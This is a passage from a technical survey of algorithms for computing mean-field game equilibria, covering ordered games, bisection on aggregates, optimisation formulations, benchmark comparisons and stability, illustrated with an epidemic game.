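| Zhang and colleagues | One loop, same speed | Uniform forgetting, weak feedback | ε⁻² |

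Without contraction, Yardim and colleagues lose their convergence rate. A policy may also have several stationary distributions, so the values they want to estimate are no longer well defined. Random fluctuations among finitely many agents may grow from one period to the next, and Yardim and colleagues leave open whether the mean-field game still approximates the N-agent game. Zhang and colleagues replace the weak-feedback condition with one that is easier to meet and allows policies without regularisation, but they prove convergence only to a neighbourhood of the equilibrium, and more samples do not remove the remaining error.

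Other recent work relies on a different structure instead of contraction. *Learning in Herding Mean Field Games* (2024) studies a class of games that may have several equilibria. According to Zhang and colleagues, its method uses a single loop, averages its updates so that they can all run at essentially the same speed, and needs about ε⁻⁴ samples. For games with long-run average rewards, Guo and Laurière also point to a 2025 analysis by Ocello and colleagues of a method that keeps each policy change within a trust region. In their 2026 survey of the field, Guo and Laurière find that sample-based guarantees still typically rely on contraction, regularisation, monotonicity or access to suitable samples.

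## Using structure instead of contraction: ordered games, a single aggregate, and optimisation

The contraction theorems cannot cover the epidemic or any other game with several equilibria. Three other kinds of method allow multiple equilibria. The first relies on an ordering of the populations, the second on the population mattering only through a few quantities, and the third on rewriting the two equilibrium conditions as a single problem.

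### Climbing from the lowest population

A game has complementarities if higher actions by others make higher actions more attractive to each player. Protecting a computer, for example, may be more worthwhile when the computers connected to it are also protected. *Mean Field Equilibrium in Dynamic Games with Complementarities* (Adlakha and Johari, 2010) studies such games with a continuum of agents and allows both reward coupling and kernel coupling.

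States and actions are numbers. One population is higher than another if, for every threshold, at least as large a share of its agents lies above the threshold. Apart from some technical conditions, the game has to satisfy the following:

- The reward does not fall as an agent's own state rises.
- Raising the action gains at least as much in a higher state, and raising either the state or the action gains at least as much in a higher population.
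- A higher state, action or population shifts the next state upwards.
- These shifts reinforce one another. For every non-decreasing function g, the expected value of g(s') also satisfies the second condition.
- Neither the available actions nor the best immediate reward falls as the state rises.

Under these conditions, a higher population raises the best response, because it makes higher actions more rewarding both now and later. If several policies are optimal, both the lowest and the highest rise. A higher policy and a higher population both push agents towards higher states. One round of the iteration, written as a map F, therefore preserves order, meaning that if μ' is at least as high as μ, then F(μ') is at least as high as F(μ).

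If μ₀ puts everybody in the lowest state, the next population μ₁ is at least as high as μ₀, because no population is lower than μ₀. Applying F to both shows that μ₂ is at least as high as μ₁, and so on. The sequence never decreases and cannot exceed the population in which everybody is in the highest state, so it converges. If the reward and the kernel are continuous, the limit is an equilibrium. It is also the smallest one, because μ₀ lies below every equilibrium and each application of F preserves that order. Starting with everybody in the highest state and choosing the highest best response leads down to the largest equilibrium in the same way. "Smallest" and "largest" here mean among equilibria in which agents in higher states take actions at least as high as those of agents in lower states.

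Adlakha and Johari prove this for both frozen-kernel iteration and one-period iteration. They prefer the one-period version, which they call myopic learning, because it requires no stationary distributions and plausibly describes how people adapt, for instance after a better security technology appears.

A small game with skilled and unskilled agents shows how little the argument needs. Let m be the skilled share. A skilled agent earns 6m per period, training costs 1, and an agent is skilled next period with probability

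0.1 + 0.3 (if they train) + 0.2 (if they are already skilled) + 0.3m.

The last term is kernel coupling, since people learn from skilled colleagues. With γ = 0.9, being skilled is worth 6m/0.82 more than being unskilled, so training is worthwhile if 0.27 × 6m/0.82 exceeds 1, or m is above about 0.506. There are three equilibria: nobody trains and m is 0.2, everybody trains and m is 0.8, or agents randomise and m is 0.506. One-period iteration from m = 0 gives 0.1, 0.15, 0.175 and so on, converging to 0.2. From m = 1 it gives 0.9, 0.85, 0.825 and so on, converging to 0.8. The best response still jumps at 0.506, but the jump is upward, so it does not prevent convergence. The method does not find the mixed equilibrium, which lies between the two limits.

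The epidemic lacks this structure. Healthy must be the higher state because it is better, and caution must be the higher action because it keeps people healthy. But a healthier population makes caution less worthwhile, which violates the fourth condition. Crowding has a similar effect whenever a popular place becomes less attractive or harder to enter.

Ordering can still help with half of the problem, the population update. If everybody is committed to full contact, we can treat infected as the higher state. An infected agent is infected next period with probability 0.9 and a susceptible one with probability 0.5x, and neither probability falls as the infected share x rises. The population update therefore preserves order. If everybody is infected at the start, the infected share falls through 0.9, 0.855 and 0.83 towards 0.8, the largest stationary share. If nobody is infected at the start,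 it stays at 0, the smallest. With kernels of this kind, repeated updating avoids the cycles that can prevent convergence, provided that it starts at one of the extremes.

Adlakha and Johari describe complementarity as a brittle property. Even the simplest dynamics, where the next state is a weighted sum of the state and the action plus noise, violate the fourth condition. The condition has to hold for every non-decreasing g, including functions that flatten out, and with those a higher action adds less when the state is already high. A change of variables restores the property for some of these games, if the reward is the sum of a part that depends on the agent's state and a part that depends on its action.

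### Bisection on a single aggregate

In many models, agents care about only one number computed from the population, such as average production or the share of free drivers. Write m = M(μ) for this number. Light gives an algorithm that searches over m directly and requires neither a contraction nor an ordered game. It keeps an interval of possible values and repeats four steps:

1. Fix m at the midpoint of the interval.
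2. Solve the single-agent problem at this m with a small entropy bonus, which gives a softmax policy.
3. Compute the stationary distribution of this policy while m stays fixed in the kernel.
4. Compute the aggregate F(m) of that distribution. If m is larger than F(m), keep the lower half of the interval. If m is smaller, keep the upper half.

The kernel in step 3 does not depend on the unknown distribution, so the step only requires solving a linear system. We never have to solve the nonlinear equation μ = Γ(μ,π) for the intermediate policies. Once m equals F(m), the distribution produces the same aggregate used in the agents' problem and the kernel, so the distribution is also stationary when the kernel responds to the population.

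The convergence proof uses the mismatch f(m) = m − F(m) and the intermediate value theorem. The entropy bonus makes the policy continuous in m. Light assumes that the chain in step 3 has exactly one stationary distribution for every m. That distribution, and therefore f, is then also continuous in m, because any limit of stationary distributions is stationary for the limiting chain, which has only one stationary distribution.

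Every value of F lies in the initial interval, so f is at most zero at the lower end and at least zero at the upper end. Step 4 preserves these signs and f is continuous, so every interval contains an m with f(m) = 0. The intervals shrink to a single point, and by continuity f is zero there too. After k halvings, the midpoint of the remaining interval differs from an equilibrium value by at most 2^(−k−1) times the length of the initial interval. The policy is an equilibrium of the game with the bonus, so the bias bound for entropy regularisation applies to it.

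This argument holds for any slope of F, although a steep slope causes plain iteration to cycle. In Light's flipping example, F(m) = 1 − m, and bisection on the interval from 0 to 1 finds the equilibrium at the first midpoint. In the chaotic two-state chain that follows the logistic map, bisection finds the stationary share of 0.75 at the second midpoint.

### The epidemic by bisection

In the epidemic, the aggregate is the infected share x. As the temperature goes to zero, F(x) approaches 5x/(1 + 5x) below the threshold of 0.1056 and 0 above it. Starting from the interval from 0 to 1, the search proceeds as follows:

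| Midpoint | Infected share it produces | Interval kept |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 to 0.5 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0 to 0.25 |
| 0.125 | 0 | 0 to 0.125 |
| 0.0625 | 0.238 | 0.0625 to 0.125 |
| 0.0938 | 0.319 | 0.0938 to 0.125 |
| 0.1094 | 0 | 0.0938 to 0.1094 |
| 0.1016 | 0.337 | 0.1016 to 0.1094 |
| 0.1055 | 0.345 | 0.1055 to 0.1094 |

The infected shares in the middle column swing as widely as they do under plain frozen-kernel iteration. The swings are harmless because the algorithm uses only the sign of the mismatch and never takes these shares as its next guess.

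The disease-free equilibrium is also a zero of f, at the lower end of the initial interval. The search moves away from it because a small assumed infected share produces one almost five times as large, which makes f negative just above 0. To find it, one has to check the end point separately.

At zero temperature, f jumps from negative to positive at the threshold without equalling zero. Bisection would still locate the threshold, but every policy it computed would be either full contact or no contact. A small temperature is enough to recover the mixture. At λ = 10⁻⁴, the value Light uses in most of his simulations, the equilibrium share is 0.10557 and the bound on exploitability is 0.0007. Undamped self-consistent iteration needs a temperature of about 2.83 to converge.

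A low temperature requires a more precise search. At λ = 10⁻⁴, the contact probability falls by about 0.0016 when x rises by 10⁻⁷, so getting the policy right to within 0.001 takes about 23 halvings instead of the eight in the table. A stopping rule based on the mismatch must also be strict. With a mismatch of 0.001, the contact probability can be off by about 0.0024. If everybody then follows that policy and the infection settles at its new level, the exploitability can be about 0.5. High precision is still practical, because each further halving requires solving only one more decision problem and one more linear system.

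### A study that needs many equilibria

Light applies the algorithm to a market of retailers who lose customers to one another when they run out of stock. The aggregate is the average unmet demand that passes to other retailers. It depends on both their orders and their stock, so the algorithm computes it from the joint distribution of states and actions. Demand has to be a whole number, and Light rounds it up or down at random in a way that preserves its mean, because ordinary rounding would make the kernel discontinuous in m.

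To find which fees a platform should charge, Light combines 13 storage fees with five sales commissions, from 30 to 70 per cent, and computes an equilibrium for each of the 65 pairs. Bisection typically takes 10 to 15 steps per equilibrium, so the whole study requires solving roughly 650 to 975 decision problems, each with only ten stock levels. The platform generally earns the most revenue when it combines a high commission with fairly cheap storage. Cheap storage encourages retailers to hold more stock, so they lose fewer sales on which the platform would earn commission. The pattern remains when Light raises the cost of shortages from 2 to 10 per unit or the price from 30 to 50.

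Other root-finding methods can take fewer steps than bisection. Like bisection, Brent's method keeps an interval where the mismatch has opposite signs at the two ends, but it uses earlier mismatches to choose the next point. In a model of firms that compete through capacity, with 40 capacity levels, it needed 23 evaluations, compared with 30 for bisection.

### Which equilibrium bisection finds

Light notes that when there are several equilibria, it is unclear which one the algorithm selects, and that this matters for policy comparisons. In the skills game, the first midpoint is 0.5, just below the training threshold of 0.506, so nobody trains. The skilled share comes out at 0.31, and the search moves down to the equilibrium at 0.2. If a 2 per cent subsidy cuts the cost of training from 1 to 0.98, the threshold drops to 0.496, so everybody trains at the first midpoint. The share then comes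 out at 0.69, and the search moves up to the equilibrium at 0.8. A researcher might conclude that the subsidy quadruples the number of skilled workers, although both equilibria exist with and without it.

Light's theorem on comparative statics avoids this problem because it applies only to the lowest and highest equilibria. If a parameter change raises F(m) at every m, both equilibria rise or stay the same, even if F is not increasing in m. In the skills game they stay close to 0.2 and 0.8, so the theorem would not support the researcher's conclusion. To find the equilibria, one can evaluate f on a grid and bisect wherever its sign changes. With a single aggregate this takes little computation, and it finds every equilibrium at which f changes sign if the grid is fine enough to separate them. Multiple equilibria seem less likely in the inventory game, where more unmet demand elsewhere gives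 retailers a reason to stock more, which reduces unmet demand. This suggests that F is decreasing, in which case it can cross the diagonal only once.

Assuming a unique stationary distribution for each fixed m is much weaker than assuming one for the nonlinear chain, and the epidemic satisfies the weaker assumption. That assumption fails, and F(m) is no longer a single number, if agents can remain in separate groups forever, as in the game with a high cost of switching between two states.

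### Learning with the aggregate fixed

When the reward and the kernel are unknown, Light replaces steps 2 and 3 with simulation, estimating the policy by Q-learning and the stationary distribution from a separate simulated path. Because m stays fixed during both estimates, the transition probabilities do not change and old samples remain valid. The method requires a simulator in which m can be set to any value, so Yardim and colleagues' objection to controlling the population applies here too.

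Estimation errors are harmless as long as they do not reverse the sign of the mismatch. Light proves that every halving keeps an equilibrium in the search interval if the algorithm acts only on mismatches larger than the estimation error. The search stops when the estimated mismatch is too small to act on.

Lower temperatures require more accurate learned values. An error of η in the action values can change the action probabilities by up to η/λ. The distance between two policies in any state is at most 2, so at λ = 10⁻⁴ this bound is uninformative unless η is below 0.0002. In the inventory experiments, each value of m took 100,000 learning updates and 200,000 simulated transitions, and the results were close to those computed from the known model. However, Light used a constant learning rate for stability, whereas his convergence theorem requires one that shrinks.

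### Several aggregates

With two or more aggregates, m is a vector and the sign test no longer works. If the first component of m is too high and the second too low, we cannot tell which part of the search region contains an equilibrium. Light instead uses Herbert Scarf's 1967 method for computing fixed points, which divides the region into simplices (triangles in two dimensions, tetrahedra in three).

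Suppose we have estimates of F at the corners m⁰, …, mⁿ of a simplex. Interpolating linearly between them gives a fixed point inside the simplex if there are non-negative weights θ₀, …, θₙ that add up to 1 and satisfy

Σⱼ θⱼ (F(mʲ) − mʲ) = 0.

A simplex passes the test if the mismatches at its corners can cancel out. Checking one simplex is a small linear problem, and Brouwer's theorem guarantees that at least one passes. The algorithm starts with the same guess for F at every corner and finds a simplex that passes. It then improves the estimates at that simplex's corners by simulation and searches again with the new values. Light proves that if the grid is fine enough, the results eventually stay as close as desired to the set of regularised equilibria, even if there are several. How fine the grid has to be depends on the game.

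The drawback is that the grid grows exponentially with the number of aggregates. Dividing the range of each of n aggregates into q intervals gives (q + 1)ⁿ vertices and n!·qⁿ simplices. With q = 100, there are 101 vertices for one aggregate, 10,201 for two, about a million for three and about ten billion for five. The algorithm simulates only at the vertices it selects, but it may have to search many simplices to find them. If every state's share is a separate aggregate, the method becomes a grid search over all distributions, so it does not avoid the PPAD-hardness of the general problem.

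Computation is still manageable with two aggregates. Light studies an economy with two groups of households that save and care about their wealth relative to their own group's average. Wages and interest rates depend on the average wealth of both groups. He refined the grid from 40 to 400 intervals per aggregate, which gives 160,801 vertices. When he doubled the dispersion of labour productivity, the gap in average wealth between the groups grew from 0.55 to 0.99, while total capital rose only from 1.416 to 1.438. Most of this change would not appear in a model whose only aggregate is total capital.

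### Optimality and consistency in one objective

Some games have neither an order nor a small set of aggregates. *MF-OMO* (Guo, Hu and Zhang, 2022) turns the search for an equilibrium into an optimisation problem that requires neither. Its theory covers games with a finite horizon and a given starting distribution, but the idea is easier to see in a stationary game.

Let z(s,a) be the share of agents who are in state s and take action a, so that μ(s) = Σₐ z(s,a). Let V(s) be a proposed value for each state, and let w(s,a) ≥ 0 be the loss from taking action a once instead of the best action. The objective is the sum of three terms:

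- **Consistency:** Σₛ' [μ(s') − Σₛ Σₐ z(s,a) P(s'|s,a,μ)]²
- **Bellman equation:** Σₛ Σₐ [V(s) − r(s,a,μ) − γ Σₛ' P(s'|s,a,μ) V(s') − w(s,a)]²
- **Complementarity:** Σₛ Σₐ z(s,a) w(s,a)

None of the terms can be negative. The consistency term is zero if the population is stationary. The Bellman term is zero if w correctly measures the loss from each action, given V. The complementarity term is zero if nobody takes an action that involves a loss. All three are zero exactly at an equilibrium, where agents behave optimally in every state that anyone occupies.

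The complementarity term comes from linear programming. A single-agent decision problem is a linear program in the shares z, with a dual in the values V. Guo and Laurière explain how the complementarity condition between the two programs characterises optimal behaviour. In a stationary population with the correct optimal values, the term Σ z w is the average amount agents lose per period compared with optimal behaviour, and the exploitability is this amount divided by 1 − γ. For full contact in the epidemic at an infected share of 0.8, the term is about 1.32 and the exploitability is about 13.2.

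An optimisation algorithm changes z, V and w together, so it does not have to solve for a best response or a stationary distribution in each round. In the finite-horizon version, each term involves at most two neighbouring periods, so the work is easy to divide among processors. An equilibrium that repels best-response iteration is still a minimum of the objective. If the algorithm stops at a positive value of the objective, it has not found an equilibrium.

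But the guarantee is only local. Guo, Hu and Zhang study projected gradient descent, which takes a small step downhill and then moves to the nearest point that satisfies the constraints. They prove that, for a broad class of smooth rewards and kernels, the method converges to equilibria if it starts close enough to one and the initial values are optimal against the initial population. If the nearby equilibrium is isolated, the method converges to that one, so different starting points can lead to different equilibria. The theorem doesn't give a usable estimate of how close the start has to be. Because the objective is not convex, a method that starts farther away can get stuck at a point that is not an equilibrium.

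Kernel coupling also makes a small objective a weaker guarantee of a good policy. If the objective is at most ε², *MF-OMO* bounds the exploitability by Cε + ε². C grows only polynomially with the number of periods T when there is no kernel coupling, but otherwise contains a factor of (1 + K)ᵀ, where K measures how strongly the kernel responds to the population. With the epidemic's value of K = 0.5, this factor exceeds 600 million after 50 periods. Small inconsistencies in the population can accumulate because each one changes the next period's kernel.

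This can happen in the stationary epidemic, so it is not only a weakness of the proof. The misleading result of fictitious play has an infected share of 0.1056 and a contact probability of 0.0295. Both actions are equally good at this share, so the complementarity term is zero. The infected share would fall by only 0.009 in one period, so the consistency term is about 0.00017. The objective is therefore almost zero, but the exploitability of the policy is about 9.7. As with fictitious play, one should recompute the population from the policy before trusting the result.

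For a finite horizon, a kernel that does not depend on μ and rewards that are linear in μ, *MF-OMO* gives a method that always terminates. In an equilibrium, either z or w is zero for each state, action and period. Once we choose which is zero in each case, the remaining conditions form a linear program, so we can try every combination. With two states, two actions and ten periods, there are 2⁴⁰ combinations, or about a trillion. Specialised algorithms avoid trying them all. The approach fails when the kernel depends on μ, because the consistency condition then contains products of unknowns.

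### A static game with the same equilibria

Elokda, Censi and Bolognani (2021), in *Dynamic population games*, take another route and convert the dynamic game into a static one. In a classical population game, several large populations each divide themselves among actions, and the payoff of every action depends on how all the populations have divided themselves. There are no states that change over time. Leaving out permanent differences between agents, the construction uses two kinds of population:

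- For each state s, a population of size 1 divides itself among the actions in the proportions π(·|s). The payoff of action a is Q^{π,μ}(s,a), the value of taking a once and following π afterwards.
- One further population divides itself among the states in the proportions μ. The payoff of state s is Γ(μ,π)(s) − μ(s), the amount by which its share would change in one period.

The Nash equilibria of this static game are exactly the stationary equilibria of the dynamic one. For the populations that choose actions, a Nash equilibrium means that no single change of action improves on π in any state. Policy iteration would then leave π unchanged, so π is optimal. For the population that chooses states, no other distribution ν may earn more than μ against the current payoffs:

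Σₛ (Γ(μ,π)(s) − μ(s)) (μ(s) − ν(s)) ≥ 0 for every ν.

Choosing ν = Γ(μ,π) turns the left side into minus the sum of the squared changes. This is non-negative only if all the changes are zero, so μ is stationary. Conversely, if μ is stationary, all the payoffs are zero and no other distribution has a higher payoff.

The reduction makes a large body of theory available, including models of how populations gradually switch to better actions. It also keeps the problem small. An alternative is to treat every deterministic policy as a separate strategy, which requires up to |A|^|S| strategies. With ten states and five actions in each, that is almost ten million strategies, whereas the reduction uses 11 populations and 60 actions in total.

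The conversion does not make an equilibrium easier to find, because the payoffs contain all the complexity of the original game. Convergence theorems for population games need further properties, such as monotone payoffs, which the construction does not guarantee. The epidemic cannot have monotone payoffs in this form, because the equilibria of a monotone population game form a convex set and the epidemic has equilibria at two isolated infected shares. Elokda and colleagues also warn that a population may never reach even a unique equilibrium. Their example is a periodic chain, which can oscillate forever like Light's flipping example.

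## How the schemes compare in tests

Few of the convergence theorems cover games with strong kernel coupling, so the schemes have to be compared by running them. In the broadest comparison, Magnino and colleagues ran eight methods on stationary games with known rewards and transitions and scored each by the exploitability of its final policy.

Two of the games that Magnino and colleagues designed by hand have kernel coupling. Particle swarm search, explained below, did best in the epidemic game with five contact levels. Boltzmann policy iteration did best in the grid game where crowds block movement, in which agents lose 1 for every period outside one corner and 0.1 for every attempted move. The researchers tuned each method on the same game they used to score it, trying many settings and keeping the one with the lowest average exploitability over four runs. A result on one game is also weak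 evidence about another, so they added random games.

### Random games with kernel coupling

The generator starts from a random transition table P⁰(s'|s,a) and lets the population change it. For each s, a, s' and y, it draws a coefficient G(s,a,s',y) from a standard normal distribution and forms the sum g = Σ_y G(s,a,s',y) μ(y). It then gives each possible next state s' a weight:

- max{0, c·P⁰(s'|s,a) + ρg} under additive coupling,
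- P⁰(s'|s,a) · max{0, c + ρg} under multiplicative coupling.

Dividing the weights by their sum gives the transition probabilities. The constants c and ρ are random numbers between 0 and 1. Additive coupling can open routes that the original table lacks, while multiplicative coupling can only strengthen, weaken or close existing ones. (If all the weights for a state and action are zero, the formula gives a row of zeros, which is not a probability distribution. With only five possible next states, this could happen in some of the small additive games.)

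Magnino and colleagues generated ten games of each of four types. The small games have 5 states, 5 actions and rewards multiplied by a factor that depends on the population. The large games have 25 states, 10 actions and rewards with an added term that depends on the population. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the final exploitability over the ten games.

| Method | 5 states, additive kernel | 5 states, multiplicative kernel | 25 states, additive kernel | 25 states, multiplicative kernel |
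|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain iteration | 1.65 ± 3.30 | 0.073 ± 0.219 | 0.0010 ± 0.0017 | 0.0002 ± 0.0006 |
| Damped iteration | 1.45 ± 2.85 | 0.040 ± 0.119 | 0.0009 ± 0.0017 | 0.00003 ± 0.0001 |
| Fictitious play | 0.62 ± 1.65 | 0.012 ± 0.024 | 0.0026 ± 0.0036 | 0.0003 ± 0.0007 |
| Policy iteration | 1.87 ± 3.59 | 0.041 ± 0.124 | 0.0030 ± 0.0046 | 0.0027 ± 0.0080 |
| Smoothed policy iteration | 2.32 ± 4.87 | 0.32 ± 0.97 | 0.0010 ± 0.0026 | 0.0003 ± 0.0009 |
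| Boltzmann policy iteration | 1.06 ± 1.86 | 0.74 ± 0.85 | 0.95 ± 0.29 | 0.93 ± 0.32 |
| Mirror descent | 2.31 ± 3.08 | 1.01 ± 0.43 | 1.44 ± 0.39 | 1.47 ± 0.45 |
| Particle swarm | 0.23 ± 0.21 | 0.18 ± 0.24 | 3.86 ± 1.90 | 4.02 ± 2.16 |

Particle swarm search has the lowest mean in the small additive games and the highest in both types of large game. The mean for plain iteration falls from 1.65 in the small additive games to about 0.001 in the large games.

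### Why the ranking reverses

Particle swarm search minimises exploitability over a set of particles. Each particle is a complete policy, stored as one number per state-action pair, and a softmax turns these numbers into probabilities. In every round, a particle keeps part of its previous velocity and is pulled, with random strength, towards the best policy it has found so far and the best that any particle has found. The search needs no gradients and can find an equilibrium that is unstable under best-response iteration. However, computing exploitability requires a new stationary distribution and a new best response for every particle in every round.

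In the two-level epidemic, this search is easy. If infected agents always choose contact and a small infection always returns, exploitability depends only on the contact probability c of susceptible agents, so the search covers only one dimension. Exploitability has a single local minimum, which is zero at the equilibrium value c = 0.224. It is 10 at c = 0, 8 at 0.2, 1.8 at 0.25 and 13.2 at 1.

In the random games, the swarm searches over 25 numbers when there are 5 states and over 250 numbers when there are 25 states. Its only feedback is a single score for the whole policy, so a worse choice in one state can mask a better choice in another. Dynamic programming instead finds the best action in every state at once.

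That explains why the swarm does worse, but not why plain iteration does so much better. The large games are probably easier for plain iteration because each state's share of the population combines inflows from 25 states instead of 5, so random differences between policies average out more and a change of policy moves the population less. The type of reward also matters. An additive population term is the same for every action in a state, so it cannot change which action has the highest immediate reward, whereas a multiplicative factor can turn negative and reverse the ranking. Magnino and colleagues changed the size of the game and the type of reward together, so their results do not separate the two effects. They also advise that a benchmark game should be hard enough for plain iteration to fail, and most of their large random games are too easy by that standard.

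If the best response hardly depends on the population, mirror descent should also succeed eventually, because each round increases the better action's lead. Its score of 1.44 therefore probably reflects a poor step size or too few rounds. Magnino and colleagues call the method highly sensitive to tuning. They still recommend it as a baseline, although it came last or second to last in all four types of random game.

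### What ten games can show

Many of the standard deviations in the table are larger than the means. Exploitability is never negative, so this indicates a few large failures among many good results. For ten non-negative scores, the standard deviation can be at most three times the mean, and it reaches this limit only if nine scores are zero. In the small multiplicative games, plain iteration, damped iteration, policy iteration and smoothed policy iteration are all at this limit to within rounding, so each essentially solved nine games and failed in one. Plain iteration's mean of 0.073, for example, comes from one exploitability of about 0.73 averaged over ten games.

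In the small additive games, fictitious play's mean exploitability of 0.62 comes almost entirely from one game, where it scored about 5.6. Its other nine scores average less than 0.08. The swarm's worst score is at most 0.86, but its other nine average at least 0.15, so leaving out each method's worst game would put fictitious play ahead. The swarm's advantage is that it had no score as high as 5.6. That may be what a user wants, but one game in ten is weak evidence that the swarm would avoid such a score again. Magnino and colleagues conclude that particle swarm search outperforms fictitious play, yet the swarm's mean is lower in only one of the four types of game.

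In the large games, Boltzmann policy iteration scores close to 0.95 with a spread of only about 0.3, so it falls short by a similar amount almost every time. The shortfall looks like bias from the temperature rather than occasional cycling, and a lower temperature might remove much of it.

### When a policy has no single exploitability

All these scores depend on each policy having a single stationary distribution. When a policy has more than one, as in the epidemic, the choice of distribution can reverse a ranking. Suppose one method returns full contact and another returns the policy of the endemic equilibrium. If the tester starts from a healthy population, full contact scores 0 and the endemic policy scores 7.8, but if the tester starts with some infection and waits long enough, full contact scores 13.2 and the endemic policy scores 0.

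Magnino and colleagues apply a fixed number of population updates, which can be too few for the population to become stationary. Under the endemic policy, the infected share after 100 updates is still about 0.138 if half the population was infected at the start, and only about 0.027 if 1 per cent was. The exact equilibrium policy then appears to have an exploitability of about 0.6 in the first case and 5.3 in the second.

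The crowd-blocking game, where nobody can enter a cell once it holds 18 per cent of the population, has the same ambiguity. Suppose that everybody heads for the rewarding corner and stays there, and that agents remain in place when a step fails. One stationary distribution has everybody in the corner, where nobody has any reason to deviate. Another has 20 per cent in the corner and 80 per cent stuck in the next cell, where they lose 0.1 per period attempting a move that always fails. Those agents would gain by no longer trying to move, so the same policy has positive exploitability under this distribution.

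A tester can avoid part of this problem by requiring each method to return a population as well as a policy. The tester can then measure how much the population changes in one period under the policy and how much an agent facing that population could gain by changing policy. Both numbers can be small for a poor policy, as with fictitious play in the epidemic, so the tester should also run the policy forward from the reported population and from several other starting points.

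### Plain iteration in an oligopoly

Cycling also occurs in models that economists use, even without kernel coupling. *Computing and Learning Mean Field Equilibria with Scalar Interactions* (Light, 2025) describes a market where each firm's state is its production capacity. Investing a raises capacity by one level with probability a/(1+a), and depreciation lowers it by one level with a fixed probability. Firms produce at full capacity, and the price is α minus average capacity m, so firms affect one another only through m.

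Light's numerical runs use 40 capacity levels, 20 investment levels up to 1, a depreciation probability of 0.51 and a discount factor of 0.98. Even at the highest investment, a firm is slightly more likely to shrink than to grow (25.5 against 24.5 per cent per period). Let F(m) be the average capacity when firms respond optimally to an average capacity of m. With α = 50, repeatedly replacing m with F(m) leads to a cycle between 8.210 and 8.910 from starting values of 7, 10 and 12. Bisection finds the equilibrium at 8.727. Averaging the two values in the cycle would give 8.560, which is not the equilibrium.

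The cause is overshooting. When firms expect more capacity in the market, they expect a lower price and invest less. Between m = 8.70 and m = 8.75, an interval that contains the equilibrium, F changes by 9.4 times as much as m. The limited choice of investment levels may contribute, since Light proves that the best investment changes continuously with m in a related version with a continuum of levels.

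Plain iteration can converge even when F is steep somewhere. With α = 45, F is just as steep between 3.70 and 3.75, but the iteration starting from 7 converges to 6.798 without passing through the steep part. A small change in demand can therefore determine whether plain iteration works, and a test with a single parameter value would not show this.

Convergence also does not show that the finite model is adequate. When Light raised the number of capacity levels from 40 to 80 and then 120, the equilibrium average rose from 8.73 to 11.40 and then 12.32. The cap on capacity therefore affects the answer far more than the cycle does.

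Light also describes a quality ladder model, where firms invest in product quality instead of capacity. The transitions are the same, and a firm's profit is proportional to its quality index divided by the market average. Better rivals lower the return on investment, so plain iteration could overshoot there for the same reason.

### The epidemic with a fixed horizon

Cui and Koeppl tested their methods on the original 50-period epidemic, where the initial infection is given, so each policy's exploitability is unambiguous. They ran 10,000 iterations at each temperature and recorded the mean, lowest and highest exploitability over the last ten. The range matters because a method that cycles can have low exploitability at some iterations, but a user would not know to stop at one of them.

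Plain iteration, fictitious play, and versions of fictitious play that averaged only the policies or only the populations all failed to converge. The regularised methods did better. Even without prior descent, their best average exploitability was 0.281 over the whole game, which is less than the penalty for keeping one's distance for a single period. At a temperature of 0.07, the computed behaviour also makes sense. Susceptible agents keep their distance while infection is high, mix the two actions once it has fallen, and stop distancing just before the game ends.

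Guo and Laurière used the same parameters with horizons of 50 and 100 periods. They compared mirror descent, fictitious play and prior descent with MF-OMO, which puts both equilibrium conditions into one objective. They minimised this objective with projected gradient descent and with Adam and NAdam, two gradient methods that adapt their step sizes. All methods started from the same uniform policy. The iteration limits gave them roughly equal running times, which is fairer than giving them equal numbers of iterations.

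With 50 periods, only MF-OMO with Adam brought normalised exploitability below 0.01. With 100 periods, the other two MF-OMO variants also did. The local convergence theorem covers projected gradient descent but not Adam, the most successful variant. The normalised scores are not directly comparable with those of Cui and Koeppl. One epidemic is also a narrow basis for ranking methods.

A low exploitability score also doesn't show which equilibrium a method has found. Guo and Laurière tested MF-OMO with NAdam on a game with five states, ten periods and at least three equilibria, starting from 20 random points around each of three equilibria. When the starting points were within 0.05 of an equilibrium, 65 to 75 per cent of runs ended nearest to that equilibrium, compared with only 25 to 45 per cent when the points were within 1.0. Almost all runs had a normalised exploitability below 0.001,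 so the score alone would not have shown which equilibrium each run ended nearest to.

### What a fair test should include

A fair test would tune each method on one set of games and score it on another, giving every method the same computing time for tuning and for the final run. It would also report the score for every game. All methods in the random-game test were run on the same ten games, so comparing them game by game would be more informative than comparing two means with large spreads. The test should report the share of games each method solves to a stated accuracy alongside the mean, because a method that usually succeeds but sometimes fails badly suits different purposes from one that is always slightly wrong.

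The test games should include some with exactly known equilibria, such as the two-level epidemic, because these would also expose errors in how the tester computes exploitability. Game size, reward coupling and kernel coupling should vary one at a time.

All four types of existing random games have kernel coupling, so they cannot show how much it hurts each method's performance. The generator makes the missing comparison easy, because setting ρ to zero in the kernel leaves the original transition table and the rewards unchanged. A tester could run every method on the same game with a fixed kernel, then raise ρ step by step to see where each one begins to fail.

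## Whether the population stays at the equilibrium: stability, multiplicity and finite numbers of agents

A pair (π,μ) can satisfy both equilibrium conditions exactly and still be a poor forecast of what a population will do. The conditions only require that a population already at μ stays there. They don't determine whether the population returns to μ after a small disturbance, which equilibrium it reaches if there are several, or whether a few thousand agents behave like a continuum.

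### A trace of infection

To test stability, we move the population slightly away from μ, keep the policy fixed, and see whether the gap grows or shrinks. For small gaps, only the slope of the population update at μ matters. In the epidemic at full contact, the update 1.4x − 0.5x² has a slope of 1.4 at x = 0, so the disease-free equilibrium is unstable, and the population stays there only if nobody brings the disease in. If one person in a million is infected, the infected share passes 1 per cent after about 28 periods.

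The endemic equilibrium passes the same test, because disturbances slowly die out under its policy. But frozen-kernel iteration ends at the equilibrium that a real population would leave, and none of the plain schemes can stop at the endemic one. An algorithm jumps between policies and populations in ways that no society does, so whether it converges or cycles is not evidence of whether an equilibrium is stable.

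Elokda and colleagues use a periodic chain to show that a population may never reach its only equilibrium. The population in this example oscillates because all agents move at the same time. They also describe an asynchronous model, which they consider more natural for large populations, in which each agent acts at random times independent of everyone else's. The population distribution μ then moves continuously in the direction μP − μ, where P is the transition matrix. If P is fixed and irreducible, μ always converges to the stationary distribution, even when P is periodic. The disease-free equilibrium remains unstable under asynchronous timing, because a small infection still grows at a rate of 0.4 per period.

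### When people adjust their behaviour

In practice people change their behaviour while the population moves. Elokda and colleagues model this with two coupled equations, one for the population and one for the policy, in which agents gradually shift towards actions that currently have higher values. One rule of this kind is the replicator dynamic. In the epidemic, it changes the contact probability c of susceptible agents at the rate

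dc/dt = η c(1 − c) A,

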